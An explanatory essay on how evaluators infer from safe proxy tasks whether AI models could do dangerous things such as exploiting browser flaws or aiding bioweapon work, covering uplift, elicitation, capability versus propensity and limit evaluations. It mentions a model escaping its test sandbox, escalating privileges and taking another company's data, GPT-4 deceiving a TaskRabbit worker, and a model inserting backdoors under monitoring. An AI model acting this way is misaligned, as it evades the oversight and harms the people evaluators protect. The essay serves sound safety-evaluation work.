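# Inferring whether an AI model can do a dangerous task from what it has done elsewhere

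## What the inference is and the terms it needs

Before a company releases a large AI model, evaluators try to find out whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. Some evaluators work for the company, others for government institutes or independent research groups. They can seldom test this by having the model do the harmful thing, so they give it other tasks and infer from the results whether it could do the dangerous one.

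A case from computer security has most features of the general problem. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in the web browser Firefox. In two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 source files. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, and the supporting material included patches (corrections to the code) that the model had written. Mozilla said it had fixed more than 100 bugs from this work, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

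An evaluator who knows only that much must infer whether the same model could exploit the flaws, that is, write a program that uses one of them to run an attacker's code on somebody else's computer. There is some reason to think it could, because exploiting a flaw and repairing it both require understanding how the code fails. But to get from crashing a browser to controlling the machine, an attacker must also arrange the computer's memory so that the failure does something useful, and then get past the protections that browser makers have built to prevent this. A good patch is no evidence that the model can do either of these things.

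Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws the model had already found and asked it to write exploits that would read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Both worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over one part of the program. An evaluator who had assumed that Opus 4.6 could exploit flaws because it could find them would therefore have overrated it.

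A month later, the same reasoning would have looked much better. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer Anthropic model and obtained 181 working exploits. They write that the company had not explicitly trained the model for this, and they attribute the jump to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. Both results are Anthropic's own, and they concern different models, so the second is not evidence that Opus 4.6 could do more than its test brought out. Still, the gap between a model's ability to patch and its ability to exploit evidently varies, so an evaluator can't measure it once and apply it to the next model.

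### Why evaluators rarely run the dangerous task itself

Firefox is a favourable case for testing because an exploit that runs on the evaluator's own copy of the browser harms nobody. The dangerous task is breaking into someone's computer without their consent, with every protection switched on, which is a crime in most countries. Carlini and colleagues kept each program under test in a container cut off from the internet. They tested closed-source software offline and followed the rules of the relevant bug bounty programme, under which a firm invites outsiders to report flaws.

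In other fields, researchers have no harmless copy of the task to test models on. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) give developing biological weapons and designing misinformation campaigns as examples of tasks that researchers cannot measure directly without ethical and security problems. Time is also an obstacle, because a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new model versions appear far more often. They suggest using inference instead. Researchers would relate the harm-related gains they measured with older models to those models' scores on public tests, then estimate the gain for a new model from its scores alone.

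Testing can also cause harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, note that evaluators of GPT-4 used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the extreme case, a badly run test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could let it do so. The knowledge a test produces is another hazard. News that a new kind of attack works may encourage others to invest in it, and someone could train a model on the questions that evaluators wrote to detect the danger.

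For that reason, much of the evidence stays secret. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws they found because nobody had patched them yet, and admitted that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that governments also classify what their own attackers can do, so an evaluator has to guess how much skill a state would bring to the same model.

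### The terms

The *target task* is the dangerous task the evaluator wants to know about. Here it is taking over a fully protected browser on a stranger's computer. A *proxy task* is a safe task that the evaluator uses instead because it needs some or all of the same skills. Anthropic's work includes several proxies, some closer to the target than others. Reproducing flaws that people had already found in old versions of Firefox is a distant proxy, and so is writing a patch. Exploiting a flaw in a browser without its sandbox is much closer, though a real attacker would also have to escape the sandbox.

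*Performance* is what the model did on a given occasion, such as producing two exploits in several hundred runs. *Capability* is what a model would reliably succeed at if someone directed it at the task with suitable prompting, tools and effort. Evaluators observe performance and infer capability from it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the theory of psychological testing to describe a capability as a property that can't be observed directly but explains and predicts success across tasks.

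A claim that a model can do a task should include the conditions under which it can. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), drawing on a philosophical analysis by Harding and Sharadin, lists among these conditions the means of access to the model, its settings, the tools available to it and the computing budget. "Opus 4.6 can exploit Firefox" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out that the model could do so with the sandbox removed and at roughly $2,000 per success. A claim that a model can do a task "reliably" should also give a success rate, and the rate that matters depends on the target task. A criminal who wants a single working exploit can pay for a few hundred failures, but an intruder who gets one attempt before the alarm goes off needs that attempt to work.

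A *latent capability* is one that a model has but has not shown in the setting where people observed the model. Opus 4.6's ability to write a crude exploit was latent while the model was only hunting for bugs and proposing patches, and it showed when Anthropic asked for exploits. A capability can stay latent for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues mention that GPT-3, an early language model, had existed for many months before researchers demonstrated how much better it did when prompted to write out its intermediate steps.

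*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Anthropic ran its exploit test from many starting points. For the bug hunt, it also gave the model a tool it calls a task verifier, which reports immediately whether an attempt has worked so that the model can correct itself and try again.

Better elicitation can raise a model's score by a large amount. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. When another team gave the same model better software for the job, the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a similar finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. On some tasks that require a model to act over many steps, the difference between good and poor elicitation was much larger than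 the difference between one model version and the next. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of effort by the evaluator.

*Propensity* is how often a model tends to do something in given circumstances, as distinct from whether it can. Two propensities matter in the software case. The first is how often the model would attack a flaw when its user had asked only for a repair. Anthropic's exploit test doesn't measure this, because the researchers requested every exploit. The second is how often the model would decline when a user explicitly told it to attack. Declining lowers the model's score, so a model that declines half of all requests can score at most 50%, however skilled it is.

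*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

Suppose novices with search engines and manuals complete 2 out of 20 exploit exercises, and similar novices who also have the model complete 10. The uplift, expressed as a ratio, is 5. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the model works alone, because it would show whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's output.

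If people without the model never succeed, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning in itself. The warning is the same whether people with the model succeed once in a thousand tries or nine times in ten, so a reader needs the raw rates too. For the software case, the evidence so far is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues relate that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The account includes no comparison group, although it is hard to believe that the same engineers would have managed this overnight on their own.

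### Where the division between capability and propensity comes from

The current scheme goes back to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and 20 colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. The paper proposed dangerous capability evaluations, to establish whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, to establish whether it has the propensity to do so. Extreme harm meant, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

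Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries, including deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. The entry for cyber-offence includes discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions inside a network and evading the people who guard it. Anthropic's bug hunt covered the first of these skills, and its exploit test covered part of the second.

The two kinds of test are separate because harm can come about in two ways. In misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, and the model need only be capable and willing to follow instructions. In misalignment, the model itself acts against what its developers intended, so its own propensities matter as well. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This cautious rule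 starts with capability and assumes the worst about the model's propensities, so it puts a capable but well-behaved model in the same class as a capable and badly behaved one until someone can tell them apart. Shevlane and colleagues expected telling them apart to be the hardest part of the programme, since good behaviour in a contrived test is weak evidence of good behaviour when the model has a real opportunity to do harm.

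The division has since become standard. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls for assessing dangerous capabilities to identify hazards, and propensities to judge how likely the harm is. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI models requires developers to consider propensities and affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do) as well as capabilities. A propensity need not involve hostility. CSET's example is the tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

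### What a success proves

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that when a model completes a task, the result conclusively establishes that it has that capability. Successes therefore set a lower bound on what the model can do, but it is unclear how far the capability carries over into another context.

They explain the difference in terms of sampling. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test, an evaluator can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. Real attacks do not come from a set that anyone has sampled, so predictions about them depend entirely on the assumption that the proxy resembles the target. Barnett and Thiergart worry mainly that a model will be able to do more in the real world than it did in the test, because a proxy may be too narrow or may rule out an approach that the evaluators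 never thought of. A test can also overstate what a model can do, as with the Firefox exploits, which the sandbox missing from the test would have stopped.

Adding up a model's separate skills is not a reliable way to judge whether it can do a task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a strong result on a reasoning task does not establish that a model can plan or carry out a task reliably. It also argues that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action when a suitable workflow combines them.

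Even a success sets a lower bound only if the evaluator describes it correctly. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of old Firefox flaws, but Anthropic was unsure how much weight to give this because some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data. If so, the result would show that the model could recall published flaws, and would be little evidence that it could find new ones. Anthropic therefore had the model look for unreported flaws in the current version of the browser. Failures raise a different problem. Barnett and Thiergart say that no number of them can establish an upper bound.

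### The two errors

An evaluator who has only indirect evidence can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm about a harmless model, and both errors do harm. If Anthropic had withheld Opus 4.6 from everyone, including Mozilla, because a model that finds flaws might also exploit them, Firefox's developers would have gone without its findings. Mozilla rated 14 of those flaws as high in severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox during 2025. If Anthropic had taken the weak exploit results as typical of its models and released Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers would have had the new ability as soon as defenders did. Anthropic instead gave the model first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers.

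The *Singapore Consensus* describes the same bind for governments, using the International AI Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma". Early precautions may prove unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared.

Vaccaro and colleagues hold that overlooking a model that helps a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They therefore recommend that a study be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, which they suggest setting at a factor of five. They also say that a statistically insignificant result should not count as proof of safety, and that researchers who want to claim safety should show that the effect lies within limits they set in advance. The argument is persuasive for pathogens, where one missed model could cause irreparable harm. It is weaker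 for software flaws, because defenders need the same skill to find them, and every month defenders go without the model leaves some flaws unfixed.

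## Defining the dangerous task and choosing safe tasks to stand in for it

An evaluator who has to rely on inference must decide exactly what to infer and which safe tasks to run. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the inference into four steps. The evaluator first specifies a risk metric, which is a number or a yes-or-no outcome that represents the harm. They then construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or includes easier parts of it, elicit the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolate from that performance to the risk metric.

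Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gives the example of a model that writes code for a company and might insert backdoors, which are hidden openings for an attacker. The risk metric is proportional to the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole time the company uses it. The proxy is a set of programming problems on which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A red team, people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out promising attacks. The researchers then use statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

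### The harm, the actor and the actor's resources

The question "Could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" is too vague to test, because a model that explains what a virus is already helps a little. The first safety policies from AI companies had this problem. OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's to "significantly enabling" a non-expert. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) objects that such wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation once models get good enough for the exact level to matter. He uses "tripwire" to mean a capability that should trigger burdensome precautions.

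His own tripwire for basic weapons concerns someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise or experience in the field. A model crosses the tripwire if it can advise this person as well as a human expert could, so that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He looked for threats with a non-trivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion.

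The right test depends on who would use the model, because a model might be useless to a beginner and still make a large difference to people with some expertise. Karnofsky has a separate tripwire for models that could raise several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts had reached in 2023. Evaluators would test for this by recruiting people with some expertise and giving them tasks that ordinarily take the best specialists. He cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just received their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

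*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same point with a picture of a ladder leading up to a gate. The harm becomes feasible at the gate, and the rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and the model may add others. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it brings an ordinary person hardly any closer to a bomb, but a state that already has centrifuges may need only the explanation. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to record what the actor already has, as well as what the model adds.

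*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends writing all this down before training the model. Each "threat profile" should identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. One capability can appear in several profiles, since a criminal group and a government would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. The evaluator can then state a risk metric. For Karnofsky's novice, it might be the share of such people who would succeed within a year with the model, compared with the share who would succeed with only search engines and textbooks.

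### Stages, and the stage that stops most people

Harming public safety often requires a chain of tasks, and NIST notes that a model may help with only some of them. The novice in Karnofsky's example would have to find a suitable laboratory procedure, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work (including working out why it failed the first few times), and release the result. Intruding into a computer network also takes several steps. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's account, models undergoing a security evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment, exploited an unknown flaw, gave themselves greater privileges, moved between systems and took information from another company, Hugging Face.

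If an actor has to complete every stage, the chance of completing the whole task can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest stage. Suppose there are four stages, and a novice who reaches each one has a 90%, 80%, 5% and 90% chance of getting through it. The chance of completing all four is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 3.2%

A model that makes the first stage certain raises the overall chance of success to 3.6%, while one that raises the third stage from 5% to 60% brings it to 39%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore test the third stage first, even if the model's help with the first looks more impressive.

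The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the largest models, calls a test of this kind a "bottleneck assessment". In its *Frontier Capability Assessments*, experts identify the bottleneck partly from historical cases, and evaluators often base the passing mark on how well human specialists perform. If novices using the model do much worse than someone with a PhD in virology, the evaluators can infer that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert level.

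The experts may also pick the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats but could still help someone in ways that nobody tested. Testing one model at a time can also mislead, because an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details. And some actors can get around a bottleneck without a model's help. A novice who has never handled a pipette could pay somebody to teach the basics. A person who already works in a laboratory faces a different bottleneck.

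### Proxies the target requires and proxies as hard as the target

After choosing the stages that matter, the evaluator can look for safe tasks to test them. A *prerequisite proxy* is a task that any model capable of the target task could also do. If the model fails it despite good elicitation, it probably can't do the target task either. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the target task also requires other things. A *whole-task proxy* is at least as hard as the entire target task. If the model passes, it can probably do the target task, but a failure may only mean that the proxy was harder than the target task.

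Suppose the target task is to find an exploitable flaw in some widely used program. An easy test is to show the model 30 lines of code and ask where the flaw is. A model that can't manage this is unlikely to find a flaw among thousands of files, but many models that pass will still fail on a real program. A hard test is to have the model find a new flaw in the current version of Firefox, whose developers have already searched it thoroughly. Success would show that the model has the capability, but a model that fails may still be able to find a flaw in one of the many programs that few people have ever checked.

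In principle, a single test could show whether a model can or can't do the target task, but it would have to be exactly as hard as that task. Suppose difficulty were a single number and experts placed the target task somewhere between 60 and 80. A test at 40 would be a prerequisite, and a test at 90 would be harder than the target. A test at 70 could be easier or harder than the target, so neither a pass nor a failure would show whether the model can do the target task. The evaluator can't narrow the range by trying the target task, because the safe tests are meant to avoid that. Difficulty also isn't a single number, since a laboratory study might demand more manual skill than the real task but much less secrecy.

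NIST's draft lists five relations that a test can have to the misuse that worries the evaluator. They run from nearly identical to loosely connected:

| Relation to the target task | Example | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Success is close to direct evidence of the capability |
| Safe version that needs the same skills | Helping a person make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | Success is strong evidence if the skills really are the same |
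| One step of the target task | Novices use the model for a particularly hard step of a laboratory procedure | Failure strongly suggests that the model would fail at the whole chain |
| Task that needs similar skills | Observing how researchers use the model for harmless work in biology laboratories | The more distant the task, the rougher the estimate |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests low risk, and success leaves the question open |

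Even the closest proxies differ from the real task in important ways. The Frontier Model Forum describes "threat simulations", in which novices attempt a large part of the attack in a safe form, some with the model and some without. Such a study doesn't depend on having identified the right bottleneck. But the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find, so a success somewhat overstates the danger. A failure may reflect too few participants or a poorly designed study, so the Forum advises caution about negative results.

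### A ladder of biology tests

Most tests of dangerous biological capability have measured prerequisites for the dangerous task. The easiest of these tests ask about facts. A model that knows little biology can't teach anyone to make a weapon, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is ambiguous, because the model may only be repeating what anyone could look up. Evaluators can write questions that are hard to answer with a search engine, but answering them still only shows that the model knows facts.

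Laboratory work requires protocols, or step-by-step plans, which researchers have to adapt to their own equipment and often repeat several times before they work. In the next test, the model might therefore try to write a usable protocol. In a harder test, it would try to find the fault in a failed experiment from an expert's description. Success at troubleshooting still wouldn't show that the model could help a beginner do the work, because a beginner may not notice what went wrong or know what to ask, and may lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

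So evaluators move on to testing whether the model can coach a beginner through practical work in a real laboratory. Even if it can, a sceptic could reply that the exercise used a virus much easier to make than a dangerous one, that the participants had a professional laboratory instead of a garage, or that a terrorist would also have to obtain materials and plan an attack. Failure is reassuring at every level of testing, but success leads sceptics to ask for a harder test.

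This worked well while models were failing. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR, who describes the AI companies as implicitly relying on low scores to justify safety. By 2025, according to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute had found models outperforming experts on certain troubleshooting tasks. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using mid-2025 models, found no significant effect on the completion of multi-stage work. A model that has passed every written test may or may not be dangerous, and its developer could have no test left that would justify expensive precautions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, has asked for evaluations that can "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks.

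A proposal from August 2024 starts with the test that would convince a sceptic, a randomized trial in which people with no expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and the others have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage, and perhaps three months. They have to find and adapt the protocol, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and learn the manual skills on their own. Anyone who succeeds receives a large payment, to give participants a reason to try hard.

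For safety, the organisers could choose a virus they know is defective and have an expert supervise. A trusted team working with law enforcement could take over the most dangerous steps. These changes make the trial feasible, but they make it easier than the real task at the points where an attacker might get stuck.

With 50 participants, the $50,000 payments alone would come to $2.5 million, before the cost of the laboratory, staff and prizes. The organisers would also have to decide beforehand what success rate among people with the AI mentor would justify restricting the model, for example 5% or 50%. High success rates both with and without the mentor would also be alarming, but restricting the model would then do little good. A trial that admitted only complete beginners wouldn't show whether the model's advice is all that someone with a month of laboratory experience needs to succeed.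 Far more people have that experience than have ever tried to make a weapon.

### Limit evaluations

Karnofsky generalises this way of working backwards. He pairs each tripwire with a *limit evaluation*, the hardest test of the capability that someone could in principle run and use within a year or so. For basic biological and chemical weapons, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. To keep the study manageable, the organisers could focus on the hardest parts and use a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans but poses a similar challenge.

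The design of his limit evaluations for other fields depends heavily on the harm. For state-level hacking, people with the skills of a moderately resourced government programme would use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part, attempting what only the best programmes have achieved. They would take no sensitive information and would disclose how they got in. For finding software flaws, professional researchers would get early access to the model, and evaluators would check whether they began finding flaws much faster.

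Researchers have already estimated how much it costs to change a vote through television advertising or canvassing. To test a model, an expert campaigner would look for the most effective way to use it. Evaluators would then randomly assign volunteers to the old methods or the new one and compare the cost per changed mind. The proxy can be nearly the same as the target task, since the harm comes from persuading millions of people and a test on a few hundred consenting volunteers does little damage.

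A model that passes a limit evaluation may still lack the dangerous capability, because it may not perform as well outside a controlled setting. But Karnofsky argues that there is no practical way to find out at that point, so a company should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. This keeps people from demanding ever harder tests, provided that everyone agrees on the limit evaluation before seeing the results.

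Few companies will want to run a study like this for every new version of a model. Karnofsky would let a team substitute any test that is easier to run, as long as it can argue that passing the test is a prerequisite for doing well on the limit evaluation. A model that fails a microbiology quiz despite good elicitation, for example, is very unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through months of laboratory work. Inventing a new pathogen isn't a prerequisite, because an amateur could work from a known one. An evaluator can check a proposed prerequisite by asking whether anyone could fail the test and still pass the limit evaluation, and one convincing example is enough to rule it out.

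NIST also suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. By similar reasoning, it suggests that red teams trying to get around a model's safeguards should use a proxy task at least as easy as the real misuse, so that if they fail, it is evidence that the real misuse would fail too.

The rule works only if a model capable of the target task would pass the limit evaluation, because a failed quiz shows only that the model would fail that evaluation. If the evaluation allows three months and a real attacker would be willing to spend two years, the model could fail it and still be dangerous. An evaluator can reduce this problem by making the limit evaluation a little easier than the target task, but this causes more false alarms.

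A company that waits for its model to pass the prerequisites before preparing for the dangerous capability is assuming that the capability will appear some time later. If one training run takes a model from failing the quiz to passing the limit evaluation, the quiz gives no warning before that model exists. The company needs time to run the expensive study, and it may also need months to build protections.

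### Deciding how to extrapolate

The choice of actor also determines who should take the test. In Redwood Research's account, the red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, so it has to be at least as capable as they are. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model and be more skilled than them. No red team can represent everyone who works on an openly available model, because outsiders may find better ways of using it years later. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve. If the red team is weaker than the actor, NIST suggests compensating by giving the team more access to the model or by dividing a complex task into parts.

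Before running the test, the evaluator should decide what each result would imply for the risk metric. The calculation can be simple when the test measures a prerequisite for the dangerous task. In the four-stage example above, if a novice using the model has only a 5% chance of completing the laboratory stage, their chance of completing the whole task is at most 5%, however much the model helps with the other stages. The evaluator still has to defend the claim that no one can do the task without that stage.

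For a whole-task proxy, the evaluator starts from the success rate in the study and adjusts it for how the study was easier or harder than reality. Providing a laboratory makes the measured rate too high, and a short deadline makes it too low. These adjustments rely on judgement, and an evaluator who makes them after seeing the result can reach almost any conclusion. Since a success sets only a lower bound on the model's ability, Barnett and Thiergart want protections to go beyond what the model has demonstrated.

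Developers can also compare models with each other. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older one that its developer judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies commonly do this. The comparison takes little work and doesn't require anyone to know how a test score translates into real harm. But any mistake in the original judgement carries over, and the comparison stops working once both models score close to 100%. A new ability that the tests don't cover, such as operating a computer, can also make the newer model more dangerous at the same score.

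### Measuring how similar two tasks are

All of this relies on experts to judge which tasks are similar. Vaccaro and colleagues want to replace some of that judgement with measurement. They would describe each task with a list of numbers and compute a similarity index from the lists. A proxy would qualify only if results on it predicted results on other tasks within a set range of similarity, with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. This means that the predictions would have to account for more than a quarter of the variation in results, in data the researchers hadn't used to build them. Researchers could extend the proxy's findings to less similar target tasks only after the proxy passed this check.

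The threshold is modest, since a proxy that just meets it leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. An appendix to the proposal sets a much lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, or an R² of about 0.06.

The appendix also contains an example with 18 numbers per task, covering matters such as complexity, knowledge of chemistry, tools and how easily others would detect the activity. The proxy is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is to plan how to acquire biological materials that could also serve a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate a similarity S of 0.78 and put it into the formula

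P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 S))

This gives an 88% chance that the proxy is good enough. The paper assumes the values 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration and doesn't estimate them from data. With those values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being good enough, so the formula isn't fit to use in its present form.

One problem with the similarity index is that it depends on the overall size of the weights researchers give to the 18 numbers. The two example tasks have a similarity of 0.06 if every weight is 1, but 1.08 if every weight is one-eighteenth. Researchers could fix this by standardizing the weights. Vaccaro and colleagues present the whole scheme as a starting point that needs experts and experiments to complete it.

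A more basic obstacle is that their procedure requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task as well as on the proxy. They can do this in the example, where the target is a written plan, but not for the production of a real weapon, where a proxy is needed most. Researchers can measure how well similarity predicts results among safe tasks, but they then have to assume that the pattern holds for tasks they can't run. The forbidden tasks also share some features that the safe ones lack: the actor must work in secret, can't ask colleagues for help, and has trouble buying materials.

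Evaluators could still use the method to decide which proxies to discard. If a test fails to predict results on similar harmless tasks, there is little reason to expect it to predict results on a dangerous one. Researchers could also rehearse the inference on a difficult task that they can run, such as making a harmless virus. They would predict the result from easier proxies, publish the prediction, and then run the task. A series of accurate predictions would justify more confidence in the proxies, but experts would still have to judge how well results on the hardest safe task carry over to the dangerous one.

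## Telling whether a model cannot do something or does not do it

Even a well-chosen proxy task only shows the evaluator what the model did. A model that writes no working exploit may lack the skill, or it may have refused, misunderstood the request or done something easier instead. A success can also mislead, because the model may have reached the right answer in a way that wouldn't help with the dangerous task.

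The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The main difficulty is explaining what trying could mean for software and why the definition needs it.

### Why the definition includes trying

A model can do a task only if it succeeds at it reliably. Harding and Sharadin argue that a single success is not enough, using the example of an imaginary program that picks every word at random. With enough luck, the program would write a correct proof or a working exploit, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics or break into computers.

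But requiring reliable success under one particular set of test conditions would be too strict. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries doesn't lose the skill in a badly lit room. A language model's performance can likewise depend on the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking each next word and any software around the model. Harding and Sharadin call these the *background conditions*. They think most researchers implicitly hold that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of them.

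They consider this definition too generous. Suppose a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model would give the right answer every time without doing any addition. Similarly, BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but researchers found that it owed much of its score to crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse when they wrote examples on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

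Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across different examples of the task when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", without claiming that the model has a will or intentions.

Leaving out successes by coincidence, one can write the idea in terms of probability:

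P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The last term is the chance of success given that the model attempts the task. Capability concerns this chance under the best conditions anyone can find, while the chance of an attempt depends on propensity. A low overall success rate doesn't show which of the two chances is low. Prompting can raise either one. According to Harding and Sharadin, showing a model a few solved examples works partly by getting it to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to write out its reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

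### Deciding whether the model tried

To find out whether an output was an attempt at a task, Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the prompt and comparing the outputs. The output should change if the change to the prompt matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. A model that is adding should give a new answer if 24 replaces 23, and the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the "+" sign. A model following the instruction to output 57 fails this test because its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. A model asked for a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but rewording the request could change its answer.

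A model can attempt a task and fail at it. Suppose a model answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the user words the question. Its answers depend on the numbers and not the wording, so by this test it is trying to add and getting it wrong.

An evaluator using this account would take four steps:

1. Write many examples of the task and decide what counts as success on each.
2. Run the model on all of them under several sets of background conditions.
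3. Discard every output that isn't an attempt, using a test chosen before seeing the results.
4. Check whether the model reliably succeeds on the remaining examples under any of those conditions.

If a model does a task when an evaluator tests it with various prompts and tools, it has the capability. If it doesn't, the evaluator concludes that it lacks the capability, but this conclusion is much less certain because the evaluator has tried only a few of the possible prompts and tools.

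The third step excludes refusals, so a refusal counts neither for nor against the capability. This fits what researchers know about training models to refuse. Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and leaves the underlying skill in place. Refusal training alters the model little compared with the earlier training, and further training easily undoes it, even unintentionally.

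If a filter blocked all of a model's harmful outputs, the model would still have the dangerous capability, but the product that includes the filter would not. An evaluator should test the product to assess the risk from ordinary customers, and test the model without the filter to assess the risk from someone stealing it.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives a small, harmless example of models not doing something they can do. Shigemura asked three models for stories and practical advice, and none of the 300 outputs he read resolved a problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without an ordinary cause. When he asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 trials. Someone who had read only the first 300 outputs might have concluded that the models couldn't produce such solutions.

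The study has weaknesses. Shigemura classified all the outputs himself, and he tallied the direct requests afterwards to check the point. Those requests also asked for examples rather than complete stories, so the two sets of prompts differ in the task as well as in what they encourage the model to write. But the result still shows that a model may be able to produce something that never appears in 300 of its ordinary outputs.

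### Where the test for trying breaks down

Evaluators can't use behaviour alone to choose between two explanations that predict the same behaviour. A model that answers 58 to 23 + 34 might add badly, or it might add correctly and then raise the answer by one. Changing the numbers and the wording won't show which explanation is right. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may have to examine what happens inside the model, and they advise humility because researchers understand so little about what happens there.

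The test is also easier to apply to sums than to realistic tasks. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. It is unclear how far an evaluator must reword a familiar question before a correct answer stops being evidence of memory. A model may also write a different exploit each time it receives the same request, so the evaluator has to compare what the programs do, which takes expertise and leaves room for disagreement.

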